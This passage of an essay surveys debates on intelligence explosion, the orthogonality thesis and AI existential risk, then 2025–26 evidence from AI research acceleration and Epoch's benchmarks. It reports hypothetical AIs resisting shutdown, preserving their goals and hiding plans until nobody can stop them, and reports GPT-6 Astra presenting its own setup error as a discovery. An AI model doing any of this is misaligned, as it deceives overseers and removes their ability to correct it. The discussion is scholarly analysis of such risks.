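Thorstad's case is strongest against the claim that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than people. It is weaker against claims about lower thresholds, because a machine might overtake every human researcher well before growth reached the limits he describes. Davidson and his co-author similarly distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and maintain that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying. Thorstad anticipates this reply. He argues that slower growth changes the danger by giving rival projects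 time to compete and the public time to react, so anyone who predicts catastrophe without an explosion must explain more fully how machines would gain control.

### Capacity and values

Hanson removed more words than Chalmers did. In his 2012 comment, he attributed the danger to greater capacity and different values. He quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry about machines that surpass us in manufacturing, scientific discovery and strategy, but replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants", and the worry still made sense.

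His view that faster change worsens the conflict between generations rests on three long trends. Humanity's total capacity has grown, that growth has sped up, and values have changed faster when capacity has grown faster.

In Chalmers's terms, Hanson cares only about H and what its owner does with it. G only explains how H could rise so fast, and other things could explain that too. Suppose automated factories could build more automated factories, each no cleverer than the last. Their number would grow exponentially, and whoever or whatever controlled them would soon have enormous physical power. Refuting every claim about growing intelligence would not remove that danger.

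However, the word "descendants" also carries assumptions. The person who reposted the comment online replied that we could also call a computer virus our descendant, and that this would be no reason to treat it like a child. Parents and children usually have much in common, including similar bodies, a language and some affection for each other. Someone would have to argue that machines resemble our children in the ways that matter.

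Hanson's commentary on Chalmers proposed handling the conflict as older generations have always handled it, through laws and contracts under which the old pay the young to keep certain commitments. Chalmers thought that people may have too little to offer vastly more powerful machines, and that such machines may have little reason to respect human law. He thought the proposal might work if the machines' values were enough like ours, but that otherwise we can't assume they will respond to payment and law as people do. G and H measure ability, so we can't infer a machine's goals from either.

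## Whether the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses

The case for existential risk from AI, meaning here the risk of human extinction, needs a premise about goals as well as one about ability, because a machine that could overpower humanity would be a threat only if it might pursue something that harms people. Bostrom supplied a premise about goals in 2012 with the orthogonality thesis, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

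In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky tries to make the thesis plausible by imagining an alien who credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. A machine that cared about paperclips for their own sake could presumably make the same plans. The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the thesis but think it uses "intelligence" in a different sense from the rest of the argument for existential risk.

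### How a change of meaning spoils an argument

An argument can fail even when all its premises are true. Marilyn Monroe was a star, and every star is a huge ball of hot gas, but it doesn't follow that she was a huge ball of hot gas. Both premises are true only if "star" means a celebrity in the first and an object in the sky in the second, and then they don't support the conclusion. If "star" has one meaning throughout, the conclusion follows, but one of the premises is false.

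Müller and Cannon find the same fault in the argument about AI, which they reconstruct like this:

1. There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

In their view, the premise about control requires general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human-like cognitive ability, including reflection on one's goals. Bostrom's superintelligence has more of this than people do, since it exceeds them in virtually all domains of interest. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to whatever goals a system has. Bostrom's 2012 paper used "intelligence" in roughly this second sense, and Legg and Hutter's measure also fits it.

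Someone might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the premises overlap. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, and that the rest of the system's intelligence might still lead it to give up a terrible goal.

### Giving the word one meaning

Defenders of the argument could try to repair it by using general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon object that people can reflect on their goals and revise them. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to think it a waste of a life. An intellect far beyond ours should also be able to revise its goals, so it is unclear why it would go on making paperclips.

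Müller and Cannon see four possible answers. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or able to but never inclined to. They might reflect on their goals but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four answers because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

But human behaviour shows only that a general intelligence can revise its goals, not that every one will, or that the new goals will be better. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that people have general intelligence and a huge range of goals. Andrew Wiles spent years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, while Hitler pursued conquest and mass murder.

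Defenders could instead use instrumental intelligence in both premises. That makes the orthogonality thesis defensible, but Müller and Cannon doubt that such a machine would escape human control. Programs like AlphaZero are already superhuman at chess and Go, and they threaten nobody because they can't consider anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, a chess computer would have to look beyond the problem its makers set and realise that it could play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply or no human opponents.

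Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine that could do what the general does could also question its final goal. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the general gives up the battle to help win the war. She changes an instrumental goal but keeps the goal it serves.

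Their main illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program. People who fear superintelligence expect it to have thoughts like these:

- It could win by bribing its human opponent, so it should rob a bank to get the money.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.

Proponents of the existential risk argument apparently don't expect the machine to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant to winning can't also work out that it should reflect on its goal. They call the line between these two kinds of thoughts arbitrary.

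Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. If relativism were true, reflection could never show that a goal was bad, and the orthogonality thesis would hold even for general intelligence. But Müller and Cannon think a relativist could call human extinction a risk only according to the relativist's own ethics, and could not discuss whether someone else's ethics was better. They add that nobody who makes the argument has stated this assumption and justified it.

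The other possibility is that a machine knows its goal is wrong but lacks the motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon doubt this is possible, and ask whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous at all. This is their weakest objection, because a machine with no interest in morality could still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximiser has to be extremely good at achieving its goal, which is what instrumental intelligence means. Everything it does to take over the world, including thinking about human psychology or ethics, can serve the production of paperclips. Häggström could not think of any aspect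 of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he proposed treating all intelligence as instrumental.

This also explains why AlphaZero is harmless. It can achieve goals in very few environments. A machine could become able to plan in many more without ever evaluating its goals.

Häggström then considered the four possibilities Müller and Cannon had listed. He agreed that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal, because Bostrom's definition requires it to surpass people in all such abilities. He thought it would sometimes do so, though how often might depend on its design. He also agreed that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, since its goal is what it acts to achieve. He disagreed about whether it would revise its goal, which he expected to happen rarely or never outside some special situations.

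His reason is that an agent has to judge a proposed change of goal by some standard, and the only standard it has is its present goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers changing its goal to preserving ecosystems. It still has its old goal, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping the present goal will nearly always lead to more. The philosopher Leonard Dung, summarising his own paper on the subject, gives the example of someone who wants their football team to win. If they stopped wanting this, they might join the other side, which would be bad for the team they support now.

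Häggström describes an exception, in which a paperclip maximiser changes its own goal. A more powerful AI captures the machine, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a mountain in Sweden. The machine rewrites its goal because agreeing will result in more paperclips.

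*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) collects other cases of this kind. It distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which more or less any intelligence and goal are compatible in any environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. The cases refute only the strong version. They don't help Müller and Cannon much, because the machine changes its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because it has gained moral insight.

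Häggström argues that the list of thoughts AlphaGo+++ could and could not have is ambiguous. Calling a thought accessible to a machine may mean that the machine can consider whether the thought is true, or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything people can, so all the moral claims on the list are accessible in the first sense. But greater intelligence can make a false claim harder to accept. For example, an intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but won't conclude that it is.

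The machine might reject "killing all humans has negative utility" for the same reason. If "utility" means the number of Go games it wins, and killing everyone would leave that number unchanged, the claim is false. Someone could object that people don't mean this by the sentence, so Häggström tried readings that don't depend on the machine's goal. One was that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments, and another was that it would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could accept either claim and still carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

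This second answer is better, because it doesn't require the machine to misunderstand moral language. It also shows that the line Müller and Cannon drew is not arbitrary. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go can use the thoughts about robbery and electricity to pursue that goal, but it has no reason to act on the thoughts about promises and suffering, even if it understands them just as well.

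### Müller's answers and the timing problem

Müller made several concessions while defending the paper online. A reader pointed out that most people who fear superintelligence think it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller agreed that the paper had assumed the stronger claim and that the argument would be different without it. Another reader thought that the goals people revise are usually instrumental ones that serve something more basic. Müller granted that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to each other, or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge the rest. This gap is important because Häggström's reply depends on such a theory.

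He also offered a tighter version of the argument. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. Its second is that there is such a prospect. This version doesn't depend on "intelligence" meaning the same thing in two premises. Müller questioned whether a single system could have both properties. But even if the system couldn't have every possible goal, the conclusion would still follow if a system able to overpower people could have one of the many goals that would be disastrous for them.

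Müller said that he and Cannon had tried not to assume moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. They assumed only that the results of reflecting on goals would not be random. A reader replied that reflection could still reliably lead to a bad result, such as the belief that humans are evil because they enslaved the machines. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a similar worry that an AI that can evaluate its own goals may be much harder to control. If people control it by coercion, it may have particular reasons to reject the goals they gave it.

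*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes Häggström's account of why a machine would keep its goal. It argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. On this view, an agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and doesn't take the necessary means to it. But a machine that gives up its goal of making paperclips no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

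The point may be correct about what rationality requires, but it doesn't predict what a machine will do. A machine that plans years ahead to maximise paperclips can foresee that changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, and can act to prevent the change. If some machines do drop their goals for no reason, nothing in the timing problem suggests they will adopt kinder ones. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* does not assume moral realism, one of its authors said in an online exchange about the paper.

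### What Häggström concedes about moral realism

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three contested claims were all true: that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent that discovers it will act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up making paperclips and do whatever morality requires.

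He also concedes that part of his argument was circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a machine that intelligent couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström had answered that if it switched for that reason, its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not to maximise paperclips. This answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a simple, stable final goal, and the Tall Order is the view that it can't.

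He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it, and concludes that people should give it some probability between zero and one. Suppose someone gives it 30%, thinks it would rule out a catastrophe, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if it is false. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 10%, or 7%, which is lower but still far from negligible.

Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because morality might not favour human survival. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world where only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon also allow that human extinction could be the best outcome ethically, though they think it would then be odd to call it a risk. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic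 that humans and AI would agree if moral truths are real, but it accepts that such an AI would follow those truths whether or not its designers wanted it to.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a possible middle position between the two extremes. A machine that repeatedly revises its goal may eventually reach one it no longer changes. Under the orthogonality thesis, this could be almost any goal, while under the Tall Order there is only one it could be. In the middle position there would be several, and designers would have to find out which of them were good for people and give the machine a starting goal close enough to one of those.

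### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Like Müller and Cannon, the philosopher Peter Railton thought that intelligence might bring morality with it. He suggested that learning to notice morally relevant facts may be so entangled with learning in general that engineers could not easily have one without the other. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replied that such arguments misread the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on them.

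Moral internalists believe that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it, so a machine couldn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong and feel no motivation to refrain. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung notes that realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

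He argues that internalism would not make anyone safer even if it were true, because it is a claim about when we may call something a moral judgement. Internalists accept that a person could teach moral philosophy brilliantly and be completely unmoved by it, but they deny that this person makes genuine moral judgements. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, they would say that it hadn't meant what it said.

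*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) is an example of how easily people infer a machine's motivation from its understanding. It collects decisions by robots and AI systems in 783 works of science fiction and tests how well language models handle them. One model showed a grasp of ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario, and the paper treats this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis allows a machine to understand ethics perfectly and still not act on it. The test shows what the model can say about a scenario, which doesn't establish what it would do in one.

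Members of the public make a similar inference. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In some of them, people rated an AI comparable to current models, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly increased its intelligence. The second time, they rated it as more moral but also more dangerous. Myers and Everett point out that the thesis allows intelligence and good behaviour to go together in practice. More capable models do tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to training that developers add for the purpose.

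Dung thinks the way to challenge the thesis is to show that a system can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. He thinks machine learning so far suggests the opposite. Engineers can train a system to maximise almost any reward they specify, including a badly chosen one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. He leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system with the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence.

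*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) tries to supply the missing connection between abilities and goals. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because organisms needed to survive and flourish, so what they learn depends on what they value. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence could develop without any values, but a much weaker reason to expect moral values, since tigers and parasites also evolved to learn what they need.

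### Mitchell and Russell

Melanie Mitchell also thinks that intelligence is hard to separate from values. Stuart Russell had asked what would happen if a superintelligent system told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019) answered in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* that this machine supposedly surpasses people in general wisdom and social skills yet lacks common sense. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would pursue its objectives with the common sense, values and social judgement "without which general intelligence cannot exist".

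Russell and Mitchell debated the subject in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that trying to create "true AI" is among the greatest existential risks people now face, and Russell argued for it. Mitchell said it would be a mistake to call a machine superhumanly intelligent if it used up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue good or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good" as a single objective. The Computing Community Consortium reported that he compared the problem to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, even when he touched his food and his family.

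Mitchell's objection works well against one version of Russell's story. If the climate machine thinks its operators would be happy with an empty planet, it has badly misunderstood them and probably isn't clever enough to defeat them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that we can't assume a superintelligence would have such a primitive understanding of morality or instructions. It adds that language models already show a high degree of moral understanding.

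In another version, the machine knows what its operators meant, but its training has given it a different objective, which it pursues. It might even use its excellent social judgement to hide its plans until nobody could stop them. Similarly, a human fraudster is more dangerous if he understands exactly what his victims want.

We could still call such a machine unintelligent, since "intelligent" often implies good sense in ordinary English. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) comes close to doing this for superintelligence. It holds that a superintelligence would, by definition, reason and reflect about morality better than any human, and would have "moral intentionality", which in people often gives way to competing desires. A machine without these qualities would then not be a superintelligence, but engineers might still build it, and it might still outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion.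 We could rule out such a machine only if we knew that those abilities depend on good judgement, which a definition can't establish.

Mitchell wrote in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intelligence that has no goals until people insert them. She expected a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing, as people do. If she is right, the paperclip maximiser may be impossible to build, however we use the word "intelligent".

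Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, whose abilities, emotions and values evolved together in social groups. She acknowledged that she couldn't prove the same would be true of machines. Human history also shows that an upbringing doesn't guarantee kindness. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) considers the broader claim that any sufficiently intelligent system is already wise, and objects that language models have become dramatically more capable in three years but still flatter their users and use tools unsafely. These failings are far less serious than a plan to kill everyone, but they suggest that machines can become much more capable without their judgement improving at the same rate.

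## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about the rival definitions

When Chalmers wrote in 2010, nobody could check whether machines that were good at AI research would build machines that were better at it. By late 2026, AI agents (language models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks) were doing part of the research at the companies that make them. Other researchers were comparing the same models on dozens of tests, and some models had solved famous problems in mathematics. These developments bear on predictions that critics and forecasters have made, though they can't show which definition of intelligence is correct.

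### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI measured how much of its researchers' work its agents could do. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

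The time an agent saves depends on both its success rate and how long somebody spends checking its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours on each task, which saves only 11 minutes. At 46%, the average falls to 2.12 hours, which saves 53 minutes, and tasks of this kind get done about 1.4 times as fast as without the agent. Doubling the success rate therefore increases the time saved almost fivefold.

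The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. If they keep the hardest tasks for themselves, it overstates what agents can do. If they have been giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise since March understates the agents' progress. The amount of AI that researchers use is harder to misread. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it would be odd to use that much computing power on agents that didn't help.

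Tasks of a few hours are only part of research. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running. If experiments are the bottleneck, as Chollet's argument suggests, agents that only write code faster won't speed up research much. An AI that was also good at choosing experiments could ease the bottleneck, because each experiment would yield more information.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one kind of research judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test used only judgements they were strongly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for agreement between humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's true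 rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was any good, so developers can't easily train models to judge one. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up after 2024, but it warns that the speed-up showed in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

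### Whether the loop sustains itself

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on overall progress is already large. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. One way to get that number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top, so the estimate is rough.

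They point out that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which better agents don't supply. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the same chips, researchers would have to become 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

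This surprised the forecasters. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. After METR's report, everyone who wrote the November update expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. The definition mentions no inner property and does not use the word "intelligence".

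They reached their forecast by several methods, which differ in whether they count the further speed-up that comes from automating the research itself:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher | Counts further speed-up from automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 | No |
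| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | No |
| Full model, matched to a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 | Yes |

Three of these methods leave out feedback and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. The forecast therefore does not depend on an intelligence explosion having begun, so a superhuman AI researcher that arrived on time would not show that one had. The full model gives the earliest date, but that date moves later when the forecasters also require the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

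AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining loop. If a laboratory's AI made research 1.7 times as fast and the figure stayed there, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. For programming or AI research to be a self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's sense, the speed-up would have to keep growing because the AI was improving, even if the laboratory got no more chips, money or staff.

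We would expect a rise from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 in November early in such a loop, but we might also see it if laboratories were buying more computing power and learning to use their agents better. Progress has accelerated before for other reasons. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its general index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the rate was 6 points a year. People worked out how to train reasoning models, so a new human idea was enough to more than double the rate.

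A better test would be to give two successive models the same chips and budget, ask each to train a successor without help, and compare the successors. If the better model's successor beat the other by at least the factor that separated the original two, and this continued for several rounds, the results would be direct evidence for the proportionality thesis on whatever measure was used. OpenAI's success rates and METR's estimate are not direct evidence for it.

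The evidence still counts against part of Chollet's 2017 essay, which argued that a superhuman AI would be no more able than a single person to design a better AI by itself. Agents well short of superhuman ability now do a substantial share of that work, and if METR is right, bottlenecks have not prevented them from speeding up the work as a whole. The evidence counts less against Thorstad's doubts, because they concern what happens over many generations of AI, and the speed-up has lasted only a few months.

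### What a point on the capabilities index means

Those 14 points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. The index looks like the single scale of intelligence that Hanson, Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt exists.

A plain average of benchmark scores would not work, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead assumes that every model has one level of capability, C, and every benchmark one level of difficulty, D. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

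score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results together, much as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough pupils sat more than one.

Here is how three imaginary models would do on two benchmarks if α were 0.1 for both:

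| Model's capability | Benchmark of difficulty 132 | Benchmark of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 80% | 20% |
| 160 | 94% | 50% |
| 174 | 99% | 80% |

The easier benchmark barely separates the two best models, while the harder one separates all three well. This is why Epoch needs new benchmarks as models improve and combines several instead of relying on one.

In this example, every 14 points multiplies a model's odds of success by about four, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds, as with Elo ratings. The zero point is also arbitrary, because Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and could have chosen other values. A model that scores 176 is therefore not 10% more capable than one that scores 160, just as a day at 22°C is not 10% hotter than a day at 20°C. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about ratios, so nobody can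 test it directly from ECI scores.

Small differences between scores may mean nothing. In Epoch's figures, OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. A score can also change while the model stays the same. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives them 169 and 166. The most likely explanation is that Epoch had added new results and recalculated the index.

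### Whether abilities rise together

The index can't show that machines have a single general ability, because its formula assumes one. If scores on different benchmarks were unrelated, the formula would fit badly. But a good fit would not prove that the scores had a single cause. Shalizi showed this for g by simulating thousands of independent abilities.

The overall score can hide weaknesses that appear in versions of the index covering only one field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields that they consider valuable, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra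 came first overall, but they called it bad at software engineering.

Abilities generally rise together when we compare AI models from different years, but may not when we compare models from the same month. Taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the two are only weakly related. Likewise, nearly every ability improves from one generation of models to the next, because developers use more computing power and train on more kinds of task. Within a generation, one model may be better at mathematics and another at programming.

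Even abilities at which machines are poor have improved quickly between generations. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio work, and human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%, about six times the original rate and about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. The professional still did better on more than four in five projects.

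Games show a similar pattern. Mantell and Stewart describe how models play Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and must plan far ahead. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models could have read a great deal about the game, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch's researchers also tested a sequel that came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest difficulty, which is easier than the original's, so its skill evidently didn't come only from what it had read. The best humans win about 95% at that difficulty.

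Developers have raised AI performance in mathematics, animation and card games within a year or so, and general changes to training are a more likely cause than separate work on each. This counts against Hanson's view that improving a mind means improving a great many parts separately. But his claim that intelligence has no single place to improve was also about speed, and it would take much stronger evidence to show that one machine could make all these gains by itself in a few weeks.

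### Two models with the same score

Epoch also tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models eleven tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had about as much background information as a new employee gets, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

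In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the AI models' work by the standards they use for colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job, because some requirements are much easier than others and a colleague who handed in work of that quality would have to revise it.

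In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In another, Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. The models did better at coding and analysing data, where the tasks were well defined. By the time of the report, Epoch had dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

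The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the ECI, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also rated their own work above better work by humans.

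The 17-point gap is less reliable than it looks because it is based on only eleven tasks. If the tasks have equal weight, a model that got everything right on two tasks where the other got everything wrong could lead by 18 points from those two alone. Even so, the comparison shows how much a single score can leave out, since an employer choosing between the two models by their ECI scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

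Uneven ability is a bigger handicap in a job than in a test, because a job usually needs every part to be good enough. Suppose a project has ten parts and a machine does each acceptably 90% of the time. If failures on different parts are independent, it gets the whole project right only 35% of the time. At 95% for each part, that rises to 60%, and at 99% it rises to 90%. A model can seem close to human level on a benchmark for each skill and still fail most whole projects. For the same reason, a modest improvement in its weakest skills could quickly let it do work it previously couldn't.

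Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the same model more favourably. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer, which excludes physical work and most of what people do with each other. He thought Fable 5.2 almost met this definition, but called it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer through simple mistakes or made-up facts. His verdict is compatible with Hong's, because a model could do most tasks as well as most experts and still not finish any of one organisation's projects to the standard it sets for its staff.

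This is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that AI would have a strange intelligence, with its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It also confirms that there may be no exact moment when a machine reaches the human level. It lends less support to their expectation that people will keep some advantages, because the gaps between people and AI have been closing and Epoch has already handed one of its tasks over to AI.

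Pearce could find some support in Epoch's results too. One of his six criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence was telling what is important from what is trivial, and a model that presents its own setup error as a discovery fails to do this. But he attributed the weakness to a lack of unified conscious experience. Epoch's results can't show that this is the cause, since human researchers, who are conscious, sometimes make the same mistake. If later classical computers overcame the weakness, Pearce would have to find another task that requires conscious experience.

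### Machines that solve open problems

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of machines doing what some critics thought they could not. Penrose believed that mathematical understanding depends on something no computer can reproduce. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold-medal score.

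In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, according to OpenAI's *Milestone* page. This is an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs, since the diagonals are longer. If we push the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles, one diagonal also becomes one unit long and there are five pairs. The model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture that, for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points.

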